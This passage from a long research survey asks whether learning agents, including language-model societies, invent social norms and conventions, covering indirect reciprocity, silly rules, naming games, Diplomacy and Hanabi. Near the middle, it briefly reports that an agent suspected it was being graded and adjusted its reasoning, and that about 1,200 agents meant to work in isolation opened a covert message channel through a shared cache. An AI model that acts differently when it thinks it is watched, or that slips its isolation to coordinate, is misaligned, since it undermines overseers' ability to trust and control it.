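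A norm in this model combines an assessment rule and an action rule. The assessment rule determines the donor's new reputation from the donor's old one, the recipient's reputation, and whether the donor helped. There are eight possible cases with two possible verdicts each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. The action rule determines whether the donor helps, given the two reputations. There are four cases, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) sets out the total of 256 × 16 = 4,096 norms.

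Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all of them for norms that sustain a high level of cooperation and that no rival strategy can invade. Only eight, now known as the leading eight, met both conditions. According to *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, these bring the average payoff close to the maximum of b − c, even when people make occasional mistakes and b is only slightly larger than c.

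All eight norms assign the same reputation in five of the eight cases. In four of these, the recipient is good, and the donor earns a good reputation by helping and a bad one by refusing, whatever the donor's reputation was before. In the fifth, a good person who refuses to help a bad one stays good. Under all eight norms, people should also help the good, and good people should refuse to help the bad.

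With these shared features, someone who refuses to help a good person saves c today but loses b the next time they need help, so refusing leaves them worse off. A person in disgrace can recover their good name by helping someone good. A good person who turns away a cheat saves c and keeps their good name, so this kind of punishment benefits the punisher, who needs no bonus to carry it out.

The eight norms differ only in the three remaining verdicts, which all concern dealings with bad recipients. Each verdict has two possible values, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. These verdicts determine what a bad person does on meeting another bad person.

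| Norm | Good person helps a bad one | Bad person helps a bad one | Bad person refuses a bad one | When two bad people meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | good | good | bad | help |
| L2 | bad | good | bad | help |
| L3 | good | good | good | refuse |
| L4 | good | bad | good | refuse |
| L5 | bad | good | good | refuse |
| L6 | bad | bad | good | refuse |
| L7 | good | bad | bad | refuse |
| L8 | bad | bad | bad | refuse |

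This fits the thesis almost perfectly. Five verdicts belong to the functional core, and a learner could in principle derive them from the problem. The other three look arbitrary, so a visitor would need three bits of information to know which of the eight norms a community follows.

They look arbitrary only under certain conditions, though. If everyone agrees about everyone's reputation and mistakes are rare, there are hardly any bad people, so verdicts about how to treat them hardly affect anyone's payoff. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) considers people who form private opinions and can therefore disagree. Cooperation is then low under L6 and L8, the two norms that condemn anyone who helps a bad person. This condemnation is presumably the reason. If I help someone whom I consider good and you consider bad, you will think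 worse of me, and the disagreement spreads.

The core holds up better when theorists consider a wider range of norms. Murase, Kim and Baek (2022), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, added a neutral reputation and used a supercomputer to search more than thirty billion possibilities. The successful norms all satisfy four rules, and the leading eight behave as a special case of them. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) allows verdicts that depend partly on chance, which makes the number of possible norms infinite, and still recovers the leading eight when chance plays no part.

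### From stable norms to norms that arise

A norm that would last if everyone followed it may still be hard to reach, as in the stag hunt. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* lets each of the leading eight norms compete with players who always help and players who never do. When there is noise, almost all of the eight have trouble evolving. With L7, the population cycles. Players who always help replace L7's followers, defectors exploit and replace the helpers, and L7 then spreads among the defectors. L7 accounts for 24.3 percent of the population on average, or 27.4 percent if its followers sometimes help when they should refuse under the norm. Even then, the population is most likely to settle on defection.

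*Stern-Judging* reports a more hopeful result from simulations in which selection acts on whole groups as well as individuals. The same norm won every time. Like L6, it approves of helping the good and refusing to help the bad, and disapproves of the reverse. But this norm is also one of the two that work badly when people keep their opinions private, so predicting which norm a society has would require knowing how its gossip works.

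In all these models the theorist writes out the possible norms and lets them compete. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, had ten agents simultaneously learn how to judge one another and how to act on those judgments. Each agent kept a number between −1 and 1 for every other agent and passed these numbers to its neighbours in a network. Nobody told the agents that a high number was good. They learned to cooperate, while agents that used a standard learning method without reputations ended up defecting. Without the step that updates an agent's opinion after a direct encounter, cooperation didn't emerge, and when agents couldn't pass their numbers on, it fell sharply.

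When every agent could gossip with every other, all ten learned the same strange norm. They tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected against, which is generally the opposite of what the leading eight do. In a network with a few well-connected hubs, the hubs learned something similar, while agents on the edge almost always cooperated. In the terms used earlier, these agents rediscovered reputation if an institution only has to do the same job, but not if it has to be the same kind of rule.

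Song and colleagues also trained each agent to keep its opinions close to the average of its neighbours' opinions. They argue that this captures a human tendency and makes gossip more consistent. This training also means the agents didn't discover for themselves that agreeing about reputations is useful.

### How much did the agents discover?

A sceptic could object that a world with a punishment beam, grey shirkers and a public record of offences already contains most of a court. This objection can be partly answered, because real bodies can hurt one another and misconduct often leaves traces. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a child who has stolen a cookie and still has chocolate on its face. A programmer who includes such features is describing the physical world in which people developed institutions, not the institutions themselves.

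That answer works for the beam and arguably for the colours. It works less well for a channel that sends every agent's opinions to its neighbours as numbers, because people needed language before they could gossip. It doesn't work for the bonus, because willingness to punish on the group's behalf is a large part of what the agents were supposed to discover.

Reciprocity between two agents needs much less help from the designer. The only punishment is to stop cooperating, which any such game allows, and random partners were enough to start it. Even so, somebody had to know that varied partners would help. A designer could probably discover this without studying human societies, by trying many training schemes and keeping those that give the agents the highest total reward.

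Reciprocity does not lead to lasting roles, such as judge or guard, in any of these experiments. Diau (2025), in *Reciprocity as the Foundational Substrate of Society*, proposes that agents that remember how each partner has treated them could develop shared expectations and then institutions. But in the last stage of the proposal, which Diau has not tested, the programmer puts institutions into the environment as fixed rules.

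Agents that can hurt one another do not necessarily use force to uphold rules. Baker also trained agents in a world called Oasis, where three agents share a food supply that can support only two. They can attack one another, and their only reward is for staying alive. After training with randomised sharing and uncertainty, a single agent suffered up to 90 percent of the deaths in an episode. The other two had formed an alliance and kept the third away from the food, although it had broken no rule.

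## Do learning agents also invent arbitrary rules?

Agents that learn from scratch can settle on an arbitrary rule, as the groups that planted blue in Vinitsky and colleagues' berry world did. The thesis allows for this but gives no reason to expect many such rules or few. If there is a reason to expect them, someone with only a closed simulation might correctly predict that a society has pointless rules without being able to name any.

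### Why a group might benefit from pointless rules

Awá men, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a grill, even the feathers, and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him for it.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) uses this case to introduce silly rules, which are enforced norms whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Obeying an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people. Silly rules can still mean a great deal to those who follow them, as the Awá's rules about arrows do.

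In their model, the members of a group of 100 meet in random pairs, and one rule applies to each meeting. One member is the potential victim and the other is a bystander. An outsider then decides whether to break the rule, and obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the outsider's choice doesn't affect the victim. Punishers lose a small amount at every meeting to show that they are willing to punish. Anyone may leave the group for good and get 0 from then on.

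If signalling is a negligible burden, staying in a group is worthwhile when more than half its members are punishers. Members don't know the true share, so they estimate it from the bystanders they have seen. A member whose experience amounts to 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates the share at 0.6, and one more non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 30/51, or about 0.59. If an upheaval destroys the member's confidence in that estimate, leaving the equivalent of 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, the estimate is still 0.6. But one more non-punisher now lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4, so the member may leave a group that was worth staying in.

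Silly rules let a nervous member keep watching bystanders at little risk. Suppose meetings about silly rules are added to the important ones until they make up nine in ten. The member then sees about ten bystanders for each meeting that could hurt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups in which 60 percent of members were punishers and an upheaval had shaken everyone's confidence. When signalling was only a small burden, about three quarters of the groups with this many silly rules survived for 250 time steps, and they kept 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and the survivors lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers fell to 40 percent, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was also an advantage because members could then expect to lose by staying.

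When members were already confident about the share of punishers, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with more of them shrank faster as the burden of signalling grew. The model therefore predicts silly rules where they impose little burden and where people are often unsure whether their neighbours will enforce the rules that matter. Nothing in the model favours a rule about feathers over one about hats. If the model is right, the functional needs of a normative system include some arbitrary rules.

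This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that people who punish breaches of silly rules also punish breaches of important ones. But someone may scold a neighbour for a bare head and ignore a theft. In a village full of such people, a newcomer who saw them enforce the dress code would wrongly expect them to punish theft too.

### The harmless green berry

The agents in that model already know how to punish. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) studied agents that had to learn both enforcement and compliance from scratch.

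Eight agents at a time walk around a grid, seeing only coloured pixels, and eat berries worth 4 points each. The berries are plentiful and come in 24 colours. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes 100 time steps to act, after which every berry gives the agent only 1 point. By then the agent may have eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one poisoned it.

An agent can fire a beam at a neighbour, in which case the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. The shooter normally gets nothing in return. But if an agent has eaten a taboo berry, all the other agents see it marked by a change of colour, and whoever then hits it gains the 35 points it loses, for a net gain of 15. The hit also removes the mark. Each punishment still leaves the group 20 points worse off.

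Köster and colleagues compared a world with no taboos, a world with a taboo on poisonous pink berries, and a world that also had a taboo on harmless green berries. Without taboos, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berries. They learned to avoid them when pink berries were taboo, and they spent consistently less time poisoned when green berries were taboo as well.

The order in which agents learned explains this. They first stopped firing at unmarked neighbours, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only afterwards began to avoid taboo berries. With two taboos, agents broke more rules early in training and so got more practice at punishing. Chasing an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so practice on eaters of green berries also helped against eaters of pink ones. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents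 with one, although they had twice as many kinds to avoid.

Differences between separately trained populations also support this. Among the 15 populations with only the pink taboo, those that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. Among the 15 with both taboos, the correlation was −0.50, just short of statistical significance.

The silly rule did less for total reward. Groups with both taboos collected more points than groups with one during the middle of training, but not by the end. Köster and colleagues think the points lost to maintaining a useless norm may explain this. Human societies always have children who are partway through learning the rules, so a temporary benefit might be enough to keep a silly rule worthwhile. The experiment did not test this because no untrained newcomers joined the population.

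The researchers chose both taboos and programmed the reward for enforcing them. They acknowledge that they did not show how norms emerge. The experiment suggests why a silly rule might benefit a group, but its agents did not invent one. Such rules probably arise by mistake. If a group of agents blamed the green berry for the delayed effects of the pink one, its members would mistake a silly rule for an important one. Which berry they blamed would depend on what they happened to eat that day. If the taboo could fall on any of 23 harmless colours, a visitor would need about four and a half bits of information to know which one it was.

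### Settling on a name

Naming experiments come closer to invention, because the experimenter gives the group a reason to agree but leaves the choice to its members. In Centola and Baronchelli's 2015 experiment, groups with no leader chose names for a face.

Animals can form simple conventions too. Researchers had given captive baboons a touch-screen game that rewarded two partners for matching colours. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) repeated the game with people. Pairs developed an arbitrary ranking of the colours and used it to choose whenever two colours appeared together. When an experienced player got a new partner, the two formed a convention faster but did not reproduce the old ranking.

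Local interaction does not always produce agreement. In the opinion dynamics simulation in *Synchronising institutions and value systems*, opinions converged only if institutions influenced them.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, gave a naming game to large language models. A program repeatedly paired two of 24 agents, and each of the two picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five games, but its instructions didn't mention a larger population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using a single letter by the fifteenth round. The oldest model took longer. Simulated agents that followed a few fixed rules and had no training on text reached agreement in a similar way.

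Populations settled on some letters more often than others, and the favoured letters differed between models. This was partly due to the preferences of individual agents. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A on their first move, and the population always settled on it. But populations also favoured one letter in cases where individual agents showed no measurable preference.

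Agents running on Llama 3.1, one of the models, show how this can happen with only two letters, Q and M. They chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 first moves, which is indistinguishable from chance, and in 48.7 percent of second moves, again showing no clear preference. On the third move, they chose M 56.3 percent of the time. This shift came from how agents responded to failure. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 percent of the time, while an agent with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Once M had a small lead, agents met it more often in successful games and copied it.

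This bias also affected how easily a convention could change. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter and counted how many it took to convert everyone else. The required share ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents that had settled on Q drifted to M even without these added agents.

Any letter would have worked, but someone who knew the model well could often have predicted the favourite. The game is biased towards one outcome, as it was for the right-handed carters. For A, the bias presumably comes from people, who put that letter first in their alphabet and in many lists. A simulated society could therefore match a human one because its agents had absorbed certain preferences before the simulation began.

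### When separate groups agree

Human populations that never meet can also converge on similar categories if they are large, as Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) found in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*. This result needs an explanation, because a larger population would seem to have more ways to diverge from others.

A simple calculation shows one way that a preference too weak to notice in any one person could lead large groups to the same choice, although the real process may be different. Suppose people have to divide a range of shapes into two categories. Each person initially favours one dividing line with probability 55 percent and another with probability 45 percent, and the group adopts whichever line has more supporters. A group of five adopts the first line about 59 percent of the time, so two such groups agree about 52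 percent of the time, only slightly more often than chance. A group of 501 adopts the first line about 99 percent of the time, so two such groups agree about 98 percent of the time.

The coin-flip calculation used twenty perfectly balanced conventions, which a simulation could match only by luck. If one option has a slight advantage in many real conventions, and large populations amplify that advantage, a closed simulation could recover more of them than the calculation implies. DeepMind's summary of the work on silly rules, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), mentions a possible example from another experiment, in which agents had to keep a river clean. They could have divided the river into territories but took turns instead, as human players of the same game did.

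However, the agents need to share the human bias to arrive at human categories. If those categories follow from how human eyes and memories work, agents that perceive the world differently may agree with each other on different categories. A programmer could give the agents human-like perception, but would have to study people to do it.

### Institutions among language models

Societies of language-model agents produce much richer institutions than berry worlds do. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents separate programming tasks and a shared machine to run their programs on. Each agent had its own deadline and a budget of 1,000 credits. Before using the machine, the agents bid, could exchange private messages, and voted on the order of access. Their instructions made bids the main basis for that order.

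Agents running on recent frontier models added arrangements of their own. Claude Opus 5 agents showed concern for their reputation in 30 percent of rounds, and GLM-5.3 agents formed coalitions in 27 percent. Agents running on smaller and older models did little of this and mostly relied on familiar scheduling rules, such as letting the shortest job go first. Some agents gave up a better slot to keep a promise. One of them wrote, "A commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." When GLM-5.3 agents kept no memory between rounds, their reciprocity, coalitions and appeals to reputation all disappeared, which makes sense because reciprocity is useless to an agent that can't remember who did what.

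The agents also made at least one arbitrary rule. One proposed settling ties in ascending order of task number, and another later applied this as the "established tie-break". Descending order would have worked equally well. But putting the lowest number first is common in the human writing and computer code on which these models trained, so the agents may have recalled the rule rather than invented it. Kumar and colleagues also describe an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, meant to work in isolation, turned a shared software cache into a message board. They invented conventions for managing shared files and labelled them HOLD and VETO, words that people already used for much the same purposes.

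Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tried to make recall less useful. Their agents fished a shared stock without being told the formula that linked effort to reward. They could see how others were doing, punish one another at a cost, and propose and vote on a rule for the whole group. Agents that could neither see others' results nor vote lasted 16 rounds on average before the stock ran out or someone starved. The average was 18 rounds for agents that could see results but not vote, and 27 for agents that could vote but not see results.

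An agreed rule clearly helped, but the rules themselves varied more with the company that made the model than with whether the researchers told the agents to start out selfish or altruistic. Models from the same company tended to produce groups with similar levels of agreement about norms. Gupta and colleagues suggest that each company's training affects behaviour in a consistent way. If so, part of what looks like the result of a society's own history comes from training that took place before the society existed.

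In Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, ten agents live in a simulated town for days. The company ran five towns from the same starting conditions, four with a different model each and one with a mixture of models. Each town started with explicit bans on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and a procedure for passing proposals with 70 percent of the vote. *Emergence World* (2026), a paper on the platform, adds that a hidden administrator carries out whatever passes, including changes to the constitution.

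In one representative run, the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no recorded crimes in just over two weeks and cast 98 percent of their 332 votes in favour. Those running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two, but they all died within a week because they neglected their own survival. In the mixed town, Claude agents committed crimes too, which suggests that their neighbours' behaviour mattered.

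The towns had a police station and a tool for reporting crimes, but according to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), reports had no effect and no crime led to punishment. The prohibitions therefore had no official sanctions behind them. A town in which everyone obeyed the prohibitions shows that its agents were already disposed to obey, but not how a society could come to have such rules.

### What the models had already read

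None of these results counts as learning from scratch, because every model had trained on human text. The remaining dispute is about how much the agents' interaction added to what the models had learned from that text.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, put this objection to the naming game. They showed 14 language models the instructions from that experiment and asked what they were reminded of. Most recognised a coordination game and knew that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Many also predicted that everyone would converge. An agent that reaches agreement because it has learned how to coordinate therefore looks exactly like one that is acting out a result from the research literature. (People can have the same problem. Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that economics students are more likely than others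 to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.)

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues point out that an agent can know the game without knowing which letter will win. They also asked several models how many opponents they faced, and every model answered that there was only one. If agents had kept the first letter that worked with one partner, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. Recall of training data also does not easily explain why a few stubborn agents could overturn a settled convention.

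This is a good defence of the claim that interaction determined which letter the agents chose. It is weaker on where their ability to coordinate came from, which matters because the thesis is about agents that have to acquire that ability too. The naming result doesn't depend on language models, however, since the simple rule-following agents also reach agreement.

Elsewhere the problem is more serious. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers, gave six frontier models the instructions from these simulations and asked them to infer each one's purpose. The models were right in 65.2 percent of cases, up from 50.8 percent for older models in an earlier pilot, so better models make the problem worse. Simulations of public goods and shared resources, like that of Gupta and colleagues, were especially transparent. Most of the models failed to infer the purpose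 in only about one in ten of them, compared with four in ten studies on the emergence of norms, institutions and culture.

The audit also repeated five experiments with the clues removed. One tested an old theory that people adjust their friendships so that the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend. When agents received a list of who liked whom, 60.7 percent of three-way relationships fitted the theory, and some agents mentioned it by name in their reasoning. When they had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4 percent. But in an experiment on how social networks grow, a few agents still ended up with far more friends than the rest, even without the clues.

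Guessing the purpose of a test can also change an agent's behaviour directly. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, one agent reasoned that it was in a negotiation exercise and considered what "the graders" would be checking. If agents behave well because they think they are being graded, their behaviour is poor evidence of how they would otherwise treat one another.

### Would older text make a cleaner test?

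Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a familiar game will stop a capable model from recognising it, and regard the problem as intractable without strict control over the training data. One form of control would be to train a model only on text written before a cut-off date such as 1900. That text would not include the Prisoner's Dilemma, Lewis's book on convention or the naming game. If agents using the model still developed reciprocity in a simulated fishery, they would not have learned it from modern social science.

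A model trained only on text from before 1900 could still be repeating what that text contains about contracts, debts, revenge, gossip and courts. An earlier cutoff would remove some institutions, but all text comes from people who already had a language and a society. The model would also be trained on less text, so it might fail only because it was less capable. Researchers would have to check that the old books contained no later prefaces or footnotes.

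*Reading the Room* (2026) handles contamination differently, testing language models on 48 silly norms designed to be absent from the models' training text. An agent that comes to follow one of these norms must have learned it from the community that enforces it. This controls for knowledge of a particular rule, but the agent still starts with a general understanding of what rules are and how people react when someone breaks them.

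A training cut-off date would be most useful for studying an institution that appeared after it. A model trained only on English text from before 1837, when Carlyle still had to explain the word "queue", could control the customers in the simulated bakery, with no instructions about order. If the customers formed a line, they would have done so with little or nothing about queues in the model's training text, though with a great deal about crowds, fairness and waiting one's turn.

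## What happens when agents trained without human data join people?

Agents that learn only from one another often settle on rules that an outsider couldn't guess. It is easiest to measure how much not knowing these rules hurts performance in games, where everyone knows the aim and the score drops when partners misunderstand each other.

There is no such disadvantage in chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by self-play, with no knowledge of the game except the rules. That exception matters here because the rules are a product of history. The bishop could have moved differently, and AlphaZero did not have to discover that it moves diagonally.

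*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2021) compared the program's opening moves over training with five centuries of human games. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves equal weight and then came to favor some of them, whereas people started with few openings and adopted more over time. In the 135 available games from before 1800, almost everyone began by pushing the king's pawn two squares. The entropy of the first move, a measure of variety, was 0.33 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits, or 3.7 moves. Across three training runs, AlphaZero's entropy fell from 4.32 bits to between 2.76 and 3.02, or seven to eight moves. Its final entropy was high partly because the training games included deliberate randomness, so the direction of change is more informative than the level.

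AlphaZero and human players nevertheless ended up with much the same knowledge. The program came to value the pieces roughly as chess theory does, and it found the standard openings. Its training runs varied more where two moves are about equally good. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can reply by advancing a pawn on the edge of the board or by bringing out a knight, a move known as the Berlin defence. Two of four training runs preferred the pawn move, with weights of 86 and 89 percent, and the other two preferred the Berlin, with weights of 89 and 93 percent. Human players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik championed it.

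So some patterns in AlphaZero's play also depend on chance events in its training. They do no harm because chess is a zero-sum game, and a player in such a game doesn't need to share conventions with the opponent.

### Joining a group that already has a rule

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) studied games in which a shared convention does matter. Its agents trained in a simulation, then joined a group that already had a convention. The group consisted of other programs, so the researchers could control which convention it followed.

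In one game, ten agents drove around a grid, gaining 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting another car. Across 20 training runs, some populations learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Either way, agents did well with the partners they had trained with. Their rewards gave no indication that a new group might drive on the other side, and agents that joined such a group scored much lower.

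The remedy was to add a few observations of the group to the training. Each observation records a situation s and the action a that a member of the group took in it. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the new agent would take the same action, and J for its expected reward in self-play. The agent then learns to raise

J + λ Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over all the observations and λ sets how much they count. If the agent would almost certainly have done what the group member did, the logarithm is close to zero. If it would have done so only 1 percent of the time, the logarithm is about −4.6, a substantial penalty.

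Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough for agents to learn the correct side of the road. That was far too few to teach an agent to drive by imitation alone, but the observations only had to bias early learning towards one side, and the agents learned the rest through self-play. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, for a simplified learning rule and games in which a convention becomes more worthwhile the more closely others follow it, such observations never make the group's convention harder to reach. Some of them make it reachable from starting points that would otherwise have led elsewhere.

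In a second game, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, which had to go to that landmark. With a different symbol for each landmark, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes, so specifying one takes almost 13 bits. Speakers and listeners that had trained separately could not communicate. A new speaker could learn the group's code by imitation alone, because it had only three symbols to learn. A new listener also had to learn to navigate, and imitation alone failed badly even with hundreds of observations. Combining self-play with relatively few observations worked for both roles.

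The remaining game was a stag hunt on a grid. A plant was worth 1 point to whoever stepped on it, and a stag was worth 5 points to each agent if both stepped on it together. Ordinary self-play never led to stag hunting, so the researchers had to change the rewards during training to create a group of hunters. New agents trained under the original rewards often learned to hunt too when they also trained on a moderate number of observations of the hunters, and they scored higher than pairs trained only by self-play.

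This last result fits poorly with Step 2 of the thesis, which holds that agents can find the functional core on their own. These agents had to observe others to learn a form of cooperation that would have benefited them both. So inheritance can help a group reach a better equilibrium, as well as choose between equally good ones.

The traffic and language results fit the thesis well, but a real observer would have less information. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) point out in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* that someone watching English traffic sees what drivers do but not everything they are reacting to. The researchers therefore added recordings of actions without the situations that prompted them, and trained a second network to distinguish the group's actions from the new agent's, while the agent learned to fool it. With that help, as few as two complete observations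 brought agents closer to the group's convention than the earlier method did. However, the recordings have to be representative, or they can push the agent towards the wrong convention.

### Diplomacy among seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone writes down orders and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack, so allies have to expect the same plan. In the "no-press" version that these researchers used, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

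Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tested it on a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Over 26 games against top human players, DORA's average score was 78 percent after a correction for luck.

Scores in the seven-player game add up to 100 percent, so equally good players average 14.3 percent each. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, scored 11.0 percent, and a single SearchBot among six copies of DORA scored 1.1 percent. Each program scored below that average when it was the only one of its kind, which suggests that the two had learned incompatible ways of playing rather than that one was better.

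Greater skill can partly make up for the wrong conventions. DORA scored 22.8 percent against copies of DipNet, a weaker program that Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). But SearchBot scored 49.4 percent against the same opponents.

DORA did even worse when it played with copies of a separately trained DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues trained this second version in the same way but with different random numbers, and a single copy of either one scored between 3 and 8 percent among six copies of the other. The problem can therefore arise between machines trained separately as well as between machines and people.

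### Staying close to human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues next argued, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), that self-play alone can't guarantee good cooperation with people, even with infinite computing power. When they started self-play from a program that had already learned to imitate people, the agent's play drifted away from human play as training went on, so they needed a way to keep it close throughout.

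They used a penalty. Write π(a) for the probability that the agent plays move a, and τ(a) for the probability that a program imitating people would play it. Instead of maximising its expected score u alone, the agent maximises

u − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the agent plays exactly like the imitation and grows as their play becomes less alike. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If each move a has a known expected score Q(a), the best policy plays it with probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

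Suppose that in some position people support an ally's attack from the north 90 percent of the time and from the south 10 percent. If both are equally good, exp(Q(a)/λ) is the same for both, and the agent also chooses north 90 percent of the time, whatever λ is. Now suppose south is better by 0.02, or two percentage points of score. The agent then chooses south 12 percent of the time if λ is 0.1, 45 percent if λ is 0.01, and almost always if λ is 0.001. The agent therefore follows human habit where the choice is arbitrary and departs from it where another move is clearly better.

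The resulting agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of types, some of which play much as humans do, each with a different value of λ. It chooses most of its own moves with a very small λ, which gives it more freedom to depart from human play.

The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, one version ranked first, with an average score of 27 percent, and the other third, with 26 percent. The margins of error in the tournament were large, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people. DORA came 32nd with 13 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from an equal share. It had beaten top players in the two-player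 game, but it did no better than average in this group, which included beginners.

### Avoiding arbitrary choices

Both remedies so far use human data or observations of the group. Another option is to train agents to avoid relying on arbitrary choices. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They win only if they choose the same lever; nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine better levers, but strangers who do this match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. A player paired with a stranger should pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out.

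Other-play trains agents to reason this way by randomly relabelling everything in the game that is interchangeable, separately for each player. An agent can't rely on "the third lever", because that lever may be the seventh for its partner, so it learns strategies that work under any labelling.

Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and share a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Agents trained by standard self-play averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play, a training method that treated the five colours as interchangeable, raised the average between agents from different runs to 15.32. Adding a training task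 designed for Hanabi raised it to 22.07.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. This gap is probably smaller than usual, because the researchers picked a self-play agent that worked unusually well with other agents.

Other-play depends on finding an option that stands out. On the narrow road, left and right are mirror images, so if drivers can't stop or signal, the method does no better than choosing at random. The designers also have to specify which features of a game are interchangeable.

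Even an agent that avoids arbitrary conventions may not understand those that people use. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tested a related method on three-player Hanabi. Its basic version, which uses no conventions, scored 20.52 with its training partners and almost the same, 20.41, with agents from other training runs. It scored only 13.10 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players. Some of the drop may be due to Clone Bot's own mistakes. But people who play Hanabi regularly develop conventions, and an agent without conventions of its own doesn't automatically know how to follow theirs.

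### Can varied partners replace human data?

Much of the research on cooperation with people uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for a joint reward. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a program to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to work with that program and compared this agent with others trained by self-play.

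Sixty people played with one agent each. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one and waited beside it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

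The difference was smaller with people than with simulated partners, probably because people worked out the agents' goals and adapted to them. Carroll and colleagues thought it possible but unlikely that the imitation helped only because it behaved less predictably than a self-play partner, in which case any sufficiently varied training would have done as well.

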